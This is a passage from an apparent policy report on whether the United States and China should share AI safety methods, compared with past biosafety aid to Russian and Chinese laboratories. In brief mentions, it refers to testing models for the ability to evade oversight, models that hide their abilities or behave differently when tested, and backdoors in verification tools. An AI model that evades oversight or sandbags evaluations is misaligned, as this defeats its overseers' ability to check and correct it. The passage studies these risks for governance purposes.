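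Sheehan's approach does not require the Americans to trust Chinese officials who claim to be testing for some danger, because detailed conversation often shows whether the officials have thought seriously about it. American scientists learned about Russian institutes in a similar way, but they could also visit the laboratories and see what people were doing. Conversation alone is much weaker evidence, because a well-informed expert can describe an excellent test that no company in his country has to pass. Sheehan also accepts that people who understand a risk may not act on it.

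MacCarthy and Schonander agree with Sheehan's approach and suggest that talks start with the risks that AI could be used for cyberattacks, help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or make errors that cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. Specialists from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they test for and reduce these risks. Senior officials would accompany them, so that neither side again sent people with the wrong expertise or too little authority. The two countries would not negotiate limits on AI or even aim for shared norms.

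MacCarthy and Schonander chose this modest agenda partly in response to more ambitious ones. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on AI development in China and modest ones in the United States. Triolo wants the two governments to agree on limits to cyber operations, the theft of AI models and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two sides must build a minimum of trust before they can make such agreements.

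Like the American proposals, Xiao's include more meetings between experts, better communication about incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. Xiao also asks for confidence-building measures on military AI and cyber security, which MacCarthy and Schonander leave off their first list. A bigger difference is that the American writers expect rivalry and chip controls to continue alongside the talks, whereas Xiao wants Washington to stop treating China only as a rival. China's government also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

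### Suspicion about motives

Many people in both countries expect the other side to use the talks for advantage. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was winning the AI race. They predicted that the United States would tighten its controls anyway. In November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. American officials had always treated chips as a separate matter, so the new restrictions don't show that the talks were insincere. But China has little reason to regard the two as separate when the same government is responsible for both.

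McGuire's position shows why the suspicion persists. He wants the United States to keep the largest lead it can, and he also wants safety agreements that would constrain China's AI. He may sincerely want both, and he too would keep chip controls out of the safety talks, but a Chinese official could still reasonably conclude that the agreements were another way to hold China back. MacCarthy and Schonander think China could draw the same conclusion if it were pressed to restrict its open-source models, which Chinese companies rely on to spread their technology abroad.

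Americans have the opposite worry, that China will offer to do more about safety in return for chips. Sheehan would refuse such a deal, because he thinks safety requires sustained effort and a government will not make that effort merely as a concession. He writes that the United States should walk away if such a deal is all Chinese officials want. Bessent has said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American companies to stay ahead. On that view, the United States might protect itself better by keeping its methods to itself than by sharing them.

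McGuire said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve given their present relationship. He thought China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up, so neither side wanted to accept limits. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks.

### The biosecurity statement

American and Chinese experts have made more detailed recommendations on biology, including the places where it meets AI. After an unofficial dialogue in Beijing in November 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association published the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*. It calls on the international community to do seven things:

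1. Make it a priority to cooperate on keeping modern biology out of the hands of non-state groups that would misuse it.
2. Assess new biological risks jointly, including those that involve AI, and strengthen global safety and security standards.
3. Invest in technical safeguards for AI tools used in biology.
4. Require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar products to screen orders and customers.
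5. Help experts to develop standards for overseeing dual-use research.
6. Guard against mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, which the two organisations think nobody should ever create.
7. Train younger specialists through exchanges, workshops and joint courses.

The fourth point is the most concrete, because governments could write it into law and inspectors could check whether companies comply. It is also relevant to AI, because someone who used a model to help design a dangerous sequence would usually still have to order the DNA, and screening orders gives the supplier a chance to refuse. The safeguard works even if the model's developer has been careless, and neither country has to show the other how its AI works.

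The joint courses resemble what Galveston offered Wuhan, though they would be for biosecurity specialists rather than people learning to run a BSL-4 laboratory. The statement's emphasis on non-state groups probably made it easier to agree, since both governments fear terrorists. The statement leaves out the possibility that the other government might misuse pathogens itself, and it contains little specifically about accidents. It has no legal force and came from two non-governmental organisations that hope to influence official policy.

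### Who receives help

Neither the official announcements nor these proposals provide for one government to pay for safety work in the other's AI laboratories. The proposals are for exchanges of information, which cost little and don't require either country to admit foreigners to its laboratories. The proposals include nothing like the regular access to Vector and Obolensk that American grants secured.

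Practical help with AI risks has gone to partners rather than to China. After announcing Claude Mythos, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. By July 2026 the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. MacCarthy and Schonander report that it included no Chinese institutions, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

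Chinese hospitals and power companies could use such a model to defend themselves, and an attack on them might do damage elsewhere. But attackers could use it to find flaws too. The American government restricted the more capable version, Mythos 5, to approved users in the United States, and Triolo called giving China access "politically radioactive". Even MacCarthy and Schonander, who favour cooperation, would not put such access on the agenda.

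## What sharing AI safety methods would give a rival

If the United States and China begin to exchange AI safety methods, each will have to decide which ones it can safely share, because some would help a rival more than others. Some techniques that make an AI system safer also make it more useful, so a rival could use them to build better products and weapons.

### Four risks and four areas of research

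Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, sort areas of safety research by how risky it would be to work on them with a rival. One of the group is Scott Singer, who later wrote the proposals on testing with Christina Knight. They name four risks:

1. The work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, which would disappoint a country that hoped to have those capabilities to itself.
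2. It may advance the rival's capabilities in particular. This matters most to the country that is ahead.
3. It may expose sensitive information about other strategic technology. Researchers who want to estimate the damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do, for example, need to know a lot about the networks it might hit.
4. It may give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that the two sides build together.

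They then consider these risks in four areas. Verification means technical ways of checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and agreed good practice. Infrastructure is the shared computers and software that safety researchers use, and evaluations are tests of what a system can do and how safely it behaves. The table summarizes their reasoning.

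| Area | Everyone's capabilities | The rival's capabilities | Sensitive information | Opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Little effect in most cases | Little effect if the check covers only facts both sides know | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security | A backdoor could let a rival fake compliance |
| Protocols | Little effect | Little effect | Avoidable if the rules stay general | No direct harm, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
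| Infrastructure | Tools for safety research also serve other research | Possible, though partners might notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power; tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, when a hard test becomes a target | Tricks for drawing out a model's best performance | Depends on the subject, with cyberattack among the worst | Small for shared test questions, larger for joint testing |

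Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperation is less difficult on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't rule it out for either of those.

Sharing protocols gives a rival little, because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. Two countries can agree that developers must test a model before release without either explaining how its own tests work. Sharing verification methods also gives away little, since a check can confirm a claim that a developer has already made and reveal nothing else. The precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, whose members may fly over one another's territory, but only with sensors whose resolution they have agreed in advance.

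Checks need careful design, because an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also sees how the building is guarded. To reduce the danger of backdoors in the checking tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in public and paying people who find flaws. Many of the tools do not exist yet. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could commit to using powerful AI with restraint, still lists checking claims of restraint between countries among the "open technical problems".

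The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, which they support with argument and examples. They did not measure how much any shared method had improved a rival's systems, and they assessed only the risks of cooperation, leaving its benefits to later work. Cooperation on verification and protocols is unlikely to backfire, but its benefits may be small. Verification lets one government check another's promises, but it does not by itself make an AI system safer, and Washington and Beijing have so far made few promises about AI that anyone could check. Protocols improve safety only if developers follow them.

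### Training on human feedback

These areas are broad, and a government would have to decide about particular methods. One of the best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer uses the ratings to train the model to give answers people prefer. Developers use this method to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A rival that used it well would have systems that behave as intended more often, although people can still use tricks to get round the safeguards of models trained this way.

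The gain in capability is also large, because a model that reliably does what it is told is more useful for almost any purpose. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a guide to unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, gives this technique as an example of safety knowledge that could help a rival build better offensive systems. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says that a developer can use the technique to instil any values in a model, including the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. The technique gives the developer more control over the model, which makes other people safer only if the developer's aims are harmless.

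However, little is left to withhold, because researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic technique in 2017. A government could still withhold unpublished refinements, but these are valuable to the companies that made them, which would probably refuse to share them anyway.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers test whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a weapon or break into computers. If it could, they can add safeguards or delay its release. Chinese companies had a lot to gain from better tests, at least until recently. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a comparison that found these companies acknowledged such testing but had not adopted it systematically. The Shanghai AI Lab was an exception, with methods close to American and British ones.

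Tests can help a developer improve a model. To find out the most a model can do, testers use techniques that draw out its best performance, and those techniques work just as well outside the test. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks so much that developers built the instruction into some later systems. A developer can also train a model to do better on a test. RAND points out that a test of skill at cyberattacks could help someone train a model in that skill.

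Guest and Williams warn that if a company merely mentions that it has started testing for some danger, listeners may infer that its models are close to being dangerous in that way. A rival that knows how advanced a country's AI is can plan around its strengths, attack its weak points or act more boldly. This risk differs from the third one that Bucknall and colleagues name, which concerns secrets in fields other than AI.

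But Sheehan argues that silence is also risky, because leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume it has none and is racing ahead recklessly. It is unclear which effect is stronger. Guest and Williams report that formal models of technology races give conflicting results on whether a race is more dangerous when competitors know each other's progress.

Work from 2026 makes finer distinctions than the original rating of evaluations. Knight and Singer propose sharing testing methods but not results, which would allow some sharing in an area that Bucknall and colleagues considered difficult. Sheehan suggests as a rule of thumb that if a technique would make a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. This is sensible, but nobody can yet measure safety as a percentage, and the rule doesn't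 account for how much more a rival might use a safer model.

Guest and Williams would discuss the technical details of one kind of test, which checks whether a model has abilities that would help it evade human oversight. No government is likely to want its own systems to escape its control, so a rival would gain mainly safety from such tests. These tests are also becoming harder to do well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei and Alibaba, calls for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide its abilities.

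### Research into a model's inner workings

A large AI model contains billions of numbers that its developer never chose individually, so even the developer cannot simply look up why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to work out why. If they succeed, a developer could look inside a model for evidence that it is safe, which would be especially useful if the model behaved differently during tests than in normal use.

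The capabilities a rival would gain are hard to predict. RAND reports that discoveries in this field have in a few cases inspired new designs for the basic building blocks of AI systems. These designs were more efficient but no safer. For example, Guest and Williams say that interpretability research seems to have contributed to models that can handle longer texts. More efficient designs would be particularly valuable to Chinese companies, because American export controls limit the chips they can buy.

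Knight and Singer's rule against discussing a model's inner workings would exclude this research. Researchers could avoid exposing company secrets by studying models that anyone can download, including many Chinese ones. They might still discover a better design by accident, but both countries would have it at the same time.

### Incident reports and risk-management rules

Other developers and regulators can use a good incident report to learn what went wrong and check their own systems for the same fault. Existing public databases rely on news articles and miss incidents that companies don't disclose. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be before anyone has to report it, and which details to share with whom.

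A rival would learn about a danger from incident reports but little about how to build a better model. A report could still describe a security flaw that nobody has repaired, or show that a system can do more than outsiders thought. Governments could avoid most of these problems by repairing flaws before reporting them and leaving out technical details. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, recommends sharing only "limited information about AI misuse or safety incidents". Americans could also learn from the exchange, since by early 2025 all three of China's regulations on AI required some form of incident reporting.

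Risk-management rules set out who must assess a danger, when, and what should happen if the result is bad. RAND's examples include a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, its counterpart from a Chinese industry alliance, and "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to add certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. A rival would learn almost nothing about building models from such rules. However, an explanation of exactly how a company audits a model may expose the model's design or training data.

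Rules and reporting duties could improve a rival's AI safety more than a new technique would. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and developers need stronger incentives to use them. A company that neglects the methods it already has would probably neglect a new one from abroad too. Rules and reporting duties address this neglect more directly, if a government enforces them.

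### Seatbelts and brakes

These estimates cover what a rival would learn. RAND also considers what the rival would do with that knowledge, and argues that giving Chinese organisations the equivalent of "seatbelts and brakes" could help them "drive faster and more dangerously". Hospitals, banks and armies are reluctant to rely on AI systems that fail unpredictably, and would be more likely to use them for important work if they were more robust and easier to control. China would then be a stronger competitor, and a failure in one of those systems could harm other countries.

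RAND compares this with the locks on nuclear weapons that the United States shared with the Soviet Union. American officials did not share them with Pakistan because they feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons more ready to launch.

RAND has no comparable evidence from AI, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* supports the first part of the argument. It describes doubts about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the use of AI agents, and calls progress on them "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". Its contributors mean this as a reason to do the research, but it is also a reason for caution for a government that worries about a rival's strength. As with the activity effect in laboratories, total harm would rise only if use grew faster than the failure rate fell.

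RAND concludes that the United States may do better to avoid technical subjects and talk about incident reporting, risk management, how to run a safety institute, and "red lines", the points at which a system's behaviour or abilities should cause alarm. Such talks would also let experts get to know each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, cites historical work by Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries need a high degree of trust to cooperate on complex nuclear safety technology, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

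RAND admits that non-technical cooperation could have the same seatbelt effect, because customers may find good rules as reassuring as good engineering. Avoiding technical subjects therefore protects American knowledge but does less to stop a rival from using AI more widely.

Other writers are more willing to discuss technical work. MacCarthy and Schonander would include alignment (making models do what people intend) and techniques for keeping models inside a secure environment. Guest and Williams pick out technical topics that are unlikely to make AI much more capable. One is how to keep several AI systems safe when they interact, a problem that simple trading programs already caused in the 2010 "flash crash" on the financial markets. Another is how to detect abnormal behavior in a system.

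Filters that remove weapons-related material from training data are an even clearer case, and the Singapore agenda recommends sharing them. A model trained on filtered data should contain less information about weapons, and users who download it cannot easily undo this. That would reduce the risk of people misusing open Chinese models, although someone who reads a detailed filter might learn which information is dangerous.

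Dividing topics into technical and non-technical therefore looks too crude. It would be better to ask whether a method improves a system at the tasks a rival wants it for, though even that is hard to know in advance. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal for exchanges within an international network of government safety institutes, warns that information that makes AI safer is not always distinct from information that makes it more capable. It sorts information into "No Brainers", a "Gray Area" and a "High Trust" category that the UK and US institutes should probably keep from the wider network.

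### Whether a rival would find the methods anyway

One reply to RAND is that secrecy only delays China, because its excellent AI researchers will sooner or later discover most of what the Americans know. RAND partly accepts this but answers that a lead of even a few months could be valuable, especially if AI progress speeds up.

Chinese research on AI safety is growing. The monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a Jewish World Review column citing figures from Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China. Many ideas also cross the border through ordinary science. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with colleagues in any other foreign country. Sheehan thinks that future breakthroughs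 may well come from China, in which case the United States would be asking China to share them.

These facts weaken the case for both secrecy and sharing. If a Chinese laboratory would discover a method on its own six months later, sharing it now would bring at most six months of extra safety and six months of extra capability. The benefit and the risk are both smaller, but the balance between them stays the same.

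The argument that rivals will find a method anyway also applies better to some methods than to others. Companies have a commercial reason to look for anything that makes a model more useful, so they will probably find such techniques quickly. They have less reason to look for a method that only prevents rare disasters. A rival might take years to develop one, or never try, so sharing it could make a real difference. The argument may therefore be weakest for methods that add little capability, but the reason to keep those methods secret may also be weakest.

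### Chinese views of the exchange

Chinese writers often start from the same shared dangers. Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) accepts that no major power wants to fall behind in AI. It argues that AI also creates risks that no country can manage alone, such as those from cyber operations, biological research and autonomous military systems.

The disagreement is more about what keeps the two countries from cooperating. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which uses the language of Chinese government policy, blames countries that treat AI as a strategic resource and impose export controls and "technological blockades". It identifies transparency, privacy and secure deployment as common ground. A reader who shares this view would probably regard an American list of forbidden safety topics as another blockade. Bucknall and colleagues'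 second risk also looks different from China's position, because a country that is behind has less to lose from an exchange and more reason to ask for detail.

An essay on China-US Focus, a website based in Hong Kong, goes further than the American proposals. Responding to Knight and Singer, it argues that the two countries should benchmark models across the border, so that they discover extreme risks before a confrontation exposes them. This could provide much better evidence than conversation. But if it meant giving foreign testers special access to unreleased models, it would be the kind of joint testing that Bucknall and colleagues thought open to abuse.

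### Weapons that work better

The seatbelt argument is most serious for military systems. A drone that selects its own targets might sometimes mistake a foreign patrol boat for an enemy warship. As long as this happens often, commanders have good reason to ground the drone or have a person approve every shot. If their engineers learn better ways to train its software, test it and detect when it is likely to be wrong, each flight is less likely to end in a malfunction, which is the benefit claimed in the shared-harm argument. But the commanders also have less reason for caution. They may send out more drones, closer to foreign forces and with less supervision, so the total number of dangerous mistakes could rise or fall.

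RAND worries that help from abroad could make an AI system good enough for an army to deploy before it is reliable enough to trust in a crisis. A single mistake at that stage could start a conflict that neither side wanted.

The same improvement can make a rival's weapons both less prone to accidents and more powerful. A missile that works exactly as its owners intend is more dangerous to the people it is aimed at, whereas hospital software that works as intended leaves nobody abroad worse off. When the methods it shares could improve weapons, a donor therefore has to weigh the benefit of fewer accidents against the harm of added military power.

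There is still a reasonable case for sharing, because armies that fear falling behind may deploy weapons before they are reliable. If the rival is going to use the drone anyway, better software makes an accidental clash less likely, and this might be worth some increase in the rival's strength. Whether it is depends on how much doubts about reliability restrain the rival's commanders, and RAND offers no evidence on that.

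Some methods carry less of this risk. Rules about which decisions a person must make and reliable ways to stop a weapon after launch add little to its accuracy, while better training and testing add more. But even a reliable way to stop a weapon could make a commander more willing to launch it.

Leaving weapons off the two countries' agenda would not be enough either. A technique that makes a civilian model follow instructions more reliably will often work on a military one too. A company that learned the technique in talks about chatbots could pass it to its country's army, and the country that shared it might never find out.

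## Where the laboratory cases and AI are alike and where they differ

The laboratory programmes differed in purpose and size, and only some recipients were rivals of the donor. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Stated reason | What the donor handed over | Conditions | What the donor could see | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and former weapons institutes in Russia | Stop scientists from selling their skills; gain access; secure pathogens | Research grants, security and safety equipment | No weapons work; project reviews; financial audits | More than 30 civilian institutes, no military ones | By 2007 little was left except research on smallpox and some final upgrades |
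| United States, Georgia and Ukraine | Secure Soviet-era collections; detect disease | New and improved laboratories, training | In Ukraine, rules on storing strains and sending copies to the United States | Inventories and laboratory practice, until the invasion of Ukraine disrupted contact | No clear end; Russian accusations, then war, then an American review in 2026 |
| United States, Iraq, the Philippines and others | Counter natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks | Renovated laboratories, courses, help with draft laws | Few public ones; the Pentagon set targets and scored progress | Laboratory practice, through reviews and visits | Still running in 2026, with a smaller budget request |
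| France and the Wuhan BSL-4 laboratory | Control disease near its source | Design, containment equipment, training for nine researchers | Chinese laws and standards; a joint committee to oversee research | The building before it opened, very little afterwards | The committee last met in 2016; no French researcher worked there by 2020 |
| Galveston and Wuhan | Build a partnership in training and research | Courses, and supervised practice for a few people | Viruses for scientific purposes only; confidentiality | The trainees while they were in Texas | The university terminated the agreements |

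None of these donors gave preventing accidents as its main reason for helping, so the cases don't directly test the shared-harm argument. They do show what happens to safety assistance when a government has several motives for giving it, as a government helping a rival with AI safety probably would.

Access depended on continuing work. Americans knew most about Vector and Obolensk while they were paying for research there, and France lost track of what was happening at the Wuhan laboratory after delivering it. According to the Congressional Research Service, American agencies understood by 2002 that they might need to make long-term commitments, and that relationships between people and institutions could do a lot to stop weapons skills from spreading. But recipients decided which institutes to open. A senior official at the Moscow science centre told GAO that, besides the closed military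 institutes, at least 15 civilian ones had received nothing from the centre by 2000.

Politics usually ended the cooperation, regardless of its results. A 2001 GAO report puts American funding for the Moscow centre and its counterpart in Kyiv at $227 million since 1994, which also covered nuclear, chemical and missile scientists. Koblentz (2026), in *U.S. Withdraws from Nonproliferation Center in Ukraine*, reports that the Trump administration plans to leave the Kyiv centre, which now runs training on biological, chemical and nuclear risks. Russia had accused the centre for years of helping to develop biological weapons, and Russian state media were delighted by the news, but this doesn't prove that the accusations caused the withdrawal.

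Nuclear security offers a parallel. In 2016 the United States and China opened a nuclear security training and research centre outside Beijing. Their rivalry has since halted the official work, according to NTI (2026), but the building and some of the personal contacts survived. Experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026 for an unofficial dialogue that NTI helped to organise.

These patterns rest on few cases. Three rows of the table describe parts of one Pentagon programme, and the other two concern one institute in Wuhan. Other donors might have done better.

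### When safer work leads to more work

A laboratory's yearly risk of a serious accident is roughly the number of dangerous operations it performs multiplied by the chance of an accident in each. Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory performs 200 dangerous operations a year, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of a serious accident. Its yearly risk is 200 ÷ 20,000, or 1 percent. A donor then pays for training and equipment that halve the chance per operation to 1 in 40,000. If the laboratory responds by tripling its work to 600 operations, its yearly risk rises to 600 ÷ 40,000, or 1.5 percent, even though each operation is safer.

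Let *g* be the factor by which aid multiplies the number of operations, and *s* the share of the original risk that remains in each one. The aid lowers total risk only if

*g* × *s* < 1.

In the example, *g* is 3 and *s* is one half, so the product is 1.5. With the same training, the laboratory would have become safer overall if its work had less than doubled. If the training had removed nine tenths of the risk per operation, the work could have grown almost tenfold and the laboratory would still have become safer.

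A donor cares about its own share of the harm, and also about what the aid does for the recipient's strength. Write *R* for the yearly risk before the aid. As in the earlier inequality, *q* is the chance that an escape reaches the donor, *L* is the donor's loss if it does, and *c* is the cost of the aid, here per year. Let *k* be the yearly cost to the donor of having a stronger rival. The aid is then worthwhile if

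*R* × (1 − *g* × *s*) × *q* × *L* > *c* + *k*.

The next table shows the result for three rates of growth, before counting *k*. It keeps *q* at one in ten and *L* at $100 billion, and assumes the programme costs $10 million a year.

| Operations per year | *g* × *s* | Yearly risk | Donor's expected loss from accidents | Net result after paying for the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 percent | Falls by $50 million | Gain of $40 million |
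| 360 | 0.9 | 0.9 percent | Falls by $10 million | Break-even |
| 600 | 1.5 | 1.5 percent | Rises by $50 million | Loss of $60 million |

The donor can tolerate up to $40 million a year of harm from a stronger rival in the first row but none in the second, even though the laboratory has become safer. A donor may therefore be right to withhold aid even when confident that it reduces accidents. *k* is probably close to zero for a course on cleaning up spills, but for a technique that makes a rival's military software more reliable, it could be larger than everything else in the inequality, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

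The factor *g* should count only the extra work that the aid causes. Suppose the laboratory had already decided to expand to 600 operations and had the money to do it. Without aid its risk would have risen to 3 percent, and the aid halves that to 1.5 percent. An observer would see the same figures as before (200 operations, then 600, and a risk that goes from 1 to 1.5 percent), but this time the aid prevented half the accidents. People who disagree about the French project in Wuhan disagree partly about how much of the work would have happened without it. French help may have lowered the risk if China would otherwise have built its own BSL-4 laboratory a few years later with worse engineering, but if China could not have managed without France, France is responsible for most of the new work.

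The calculation also treats every operation as equally dangerous, but a laboratory that moves from a livestock disease to an influenza virus raises *q* and *L* as well as *g*. And the calculation leaves out the benefits of the extra work, such as a vaccine, which might justify some additional risk.

AI use will grow a great deal whatever donors do, since companies in both countries are already deploying their systems as fast as they can. Most of that growth therefore belongs in the baseline. A safety method is likely to cause the largest share of growth where customers hold back because they don't trust the technology, as armies and hospitals often do. For a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already use, a safety method probably changes *s* a good deal but hardly changes *g*.

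### How harm spreads

*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, an online essay, emphasises that pathogens have a limited target because they attack living bodies. Human bodies change little, have evolved defences, and are the subject of an enormous research effort. An AI system could do damage through computer networks, financial markets, courts, power grids or political institutions, few of which were built to withstand it. Readers of the essay replied that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and that few immunologists would call their field well understood. Both points are right, but when a new respiratory virus appears, health officials still know to find the patients, trace their contacts and isolate them, even before anyone has identified the virus. After an AI failure, officials may not know at first whether they need to disconnect a server, correct a bank's records or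 reassure a military commander.

AI systems, like pathogens, vary in how easily their harm can cross borders. If a diagnostic program in a Chinese hospital gives wrong answers, it harms that hospital's patients, much as the *Brucella* leak in Lanzhou harmed people nearby. An agent with internet access can immediately affect other countries, and a model that anyone can download is already available abroad before anything goes wrong. A government considering helping a rival should therefore ask which systems the help would make safer. The shared-harm argument is weak for the hospital program and much stronger for the agent.

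Accidents in different laboratories are also more or less independent. When a technician in Beijing makes a mistake, a technician in Lyon is no more likely to make the same one. Copies of an AI model, however, share their faults. The agents that broke into Hugging Face all ran on one company's models. Multiplying the number of operations by the chance of failure still gives the average number of failures, but the failures may all happen at once. Hospitals or power companies that rely on the same model could lose it on the same day.

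Help can also be more valuable in AI, because a developer who repairs a fault in a model can send the correction to every customer who uses it over the internet, while retraining a technician doesn't improve thousands of laboratories. Helping one large Chinese developer could therefore prevent more accidents than helping one laboratory. Open models are an exception, because people who have downloaded an old version can keep using it.

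### Whether safety can be separated from capability

An exhaust filter lets people work with a virus without making it more infectious. A BSL-4 laboratory with trained staff lets them work with viruses they could not otherwise handle, but it doesn't change the viruses either. Training a model on human feedback changes the model itself, and the safer version is usually the more useful one. The main worry in helping laboratories is that people will do more dangerous work, and a donor helping with AI safety also has to worry that its help will improve the product.

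Civilian help could not always be cleanly separated from help with weapons work in laboratories either. In 1999 the United States spent about $500,000 on a rodent-breeding facility at an institute in Pushchino, south of Moscow, so that it could carry out clinical tests to international standards and supply animals to researchers across Russia. The Soviet defence ministry had built the institute's large animal house ten years earlier for $18 million. GAO describes this as ordinary civilian research, and an American scientist who toured the animal house thought it would be an asset to Russian biotechnology. But better animals help anyone who tests biological products, including people who test weapons. Joint research raised the same problem because it kept scientists in practice.

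Laboratory aid ranged from fences, which added almost nothing to what a scientist could do, to research grants, which added a lot. Help with AI safety varies too, from incident reports, which add little to what a developer can do, to feedback training, which adds a lot. But biologists had thought for decades about how much different activities added, while AI researchers often can't tell in advance.

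### Known practice and borrowed safety levels

Galveston could teach safe practice because standards for it already existed. Hadshar's 2023 survey, *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity*, found many different national and international standards. According to *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, more than 200 contributors from scientific societies, federal agencies and the public helped produce the American manual that defines the biosafety levels. Many organisations base their own rules on the manual. A trainee who learns to check a suit for leaks is learning a practice that laboratories elsewhere also regard as correct.

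AI developers have no equivalent body of practice. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* now overstates the gap when it claims that AI has no standards, no clear rules on what to report, and nobody to receive the reports. Chinese regulations require some reporting, several companies have published safety frameworks, and Bucknall and colleagues mention voluntary commitments that a Chinese government think tank drafted and several leading Chinese developers signed. But these documents help little with the technical problem of making a powerful model reliable. Bucknall and colleagues call formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, severely underdeveloped for language models and complex agents.

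Unlike AI developers, laboratory workers also have a personal reason to follow safety rules. According to the essay, researchers generally accept precautions because their own health depends on them. The student in Beijing and the scientist in Taipei who caught SARS were among the first victims of the lapses in their laboratories. A donor who gives a laboratory good gloves can therefore expect people to wear them, although long shifts and bad management may get in the way. An AI engineer who skips a safety test is in no more danger than anybody else, so when a donor gives an AI company a good test, the company's managers or regulators have to supply another reason to use it.

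Biosafety has already influenced AI practice by a different route. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about how it would develop its models. The policy defines AI safety levels "modeled loosely after" the American biosafety levels. Each level corresponds to a threshold of capability, and more capable models need stricter precautions, just as more dangerous organisms need more containment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures keep the risk acceptable.

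Biosafety levels mainly protect against accidents, while Anthropic applied its levels both to models that act against their designers' intentions and to people who misuse a model, for example to make a biological weapon. Assigning a level is also harder for Anthropic. A biosafety officer can usually look up how an organism spreads and whether a vaccine exists, but an AI developer has to test what a new model can do, and the model may perform differently outside the test. Anthropic wrote its scheme for itself, while the biosafety manual has contributors from many institutions.

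This borrowing of standards had little in common with foreign aid, since no government paid for it and nobody gained access to a rival's premises. It is evidence that people in AI find the structure of biosafety rules useful, but it doesn't show whether helping a rival would work. It does suggest a cheap way of helping. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the governance of these risks should be "exportable", and a Chinese company could adopt a similar set of levels without seeing an American model or showing anyone its own. American officials could then read the rules but would not know whether anyone obeyed them, which was the difficulty the French had with China's rules on pathogens.

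### What an outsider can check

Some laboratory equipment gives visitors a reason to ask questions. GAO's auditors saw one of Vector's two large aerosol chambers, which researchers could use to study how organisms behave in the air. Such chambers matter for weapons but also have legitimate uses. Pentagon officials said that neither chamber had been used for years. An American who returned to the institute regularly could have noticed if either was back in use. Such observations were useful evidence, though far from proof.

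An inspector can learn less from a data centre than from a laboratory. He can count the chips and measure the electricity, but the same chips can train a translation program or a targeting system. Bucknall and colleagues add that any method for verifying how developers use computing power would probably have to withstand tampering. A trained model is also easier to hide than a laboratory, because it is a file of numbers that someone can quickly copy to another building. Pathogens pose a similar problem, since a scientist can grow a new stock from a single vial, but this still requires a laboratory and some skill.

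AI models that have been released to the public are much easier to check than laboratories. The American government tested DeepSeek's model without visiting China, because the company had released it, whereas nobody could have tested the Wuhan laboratory's work from Texas. A government can measure how easily an open model's safeguards fail, publish the results and test the next version for improvement, all without permission or a grant. It learns nothing this way about models that a company or an army keeps for itself, and for those it is in a worse position than the Americans were at Vector.

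### Expertise, money and military use

France could offer China a laboratory design that already worked in Lyon, but the United States has no finished design for safe AI to offer, although RAND judged in January 2025 that it clearly led China in technical safety research. RAND also thought that China might have more to teach about regulation and incident reporting, so the relationship would be less one-sided than the laboratory programmes were. The comparison with Galveston and its trainees therefore fits only some subjects, and "donor" may not be a good word for either country.

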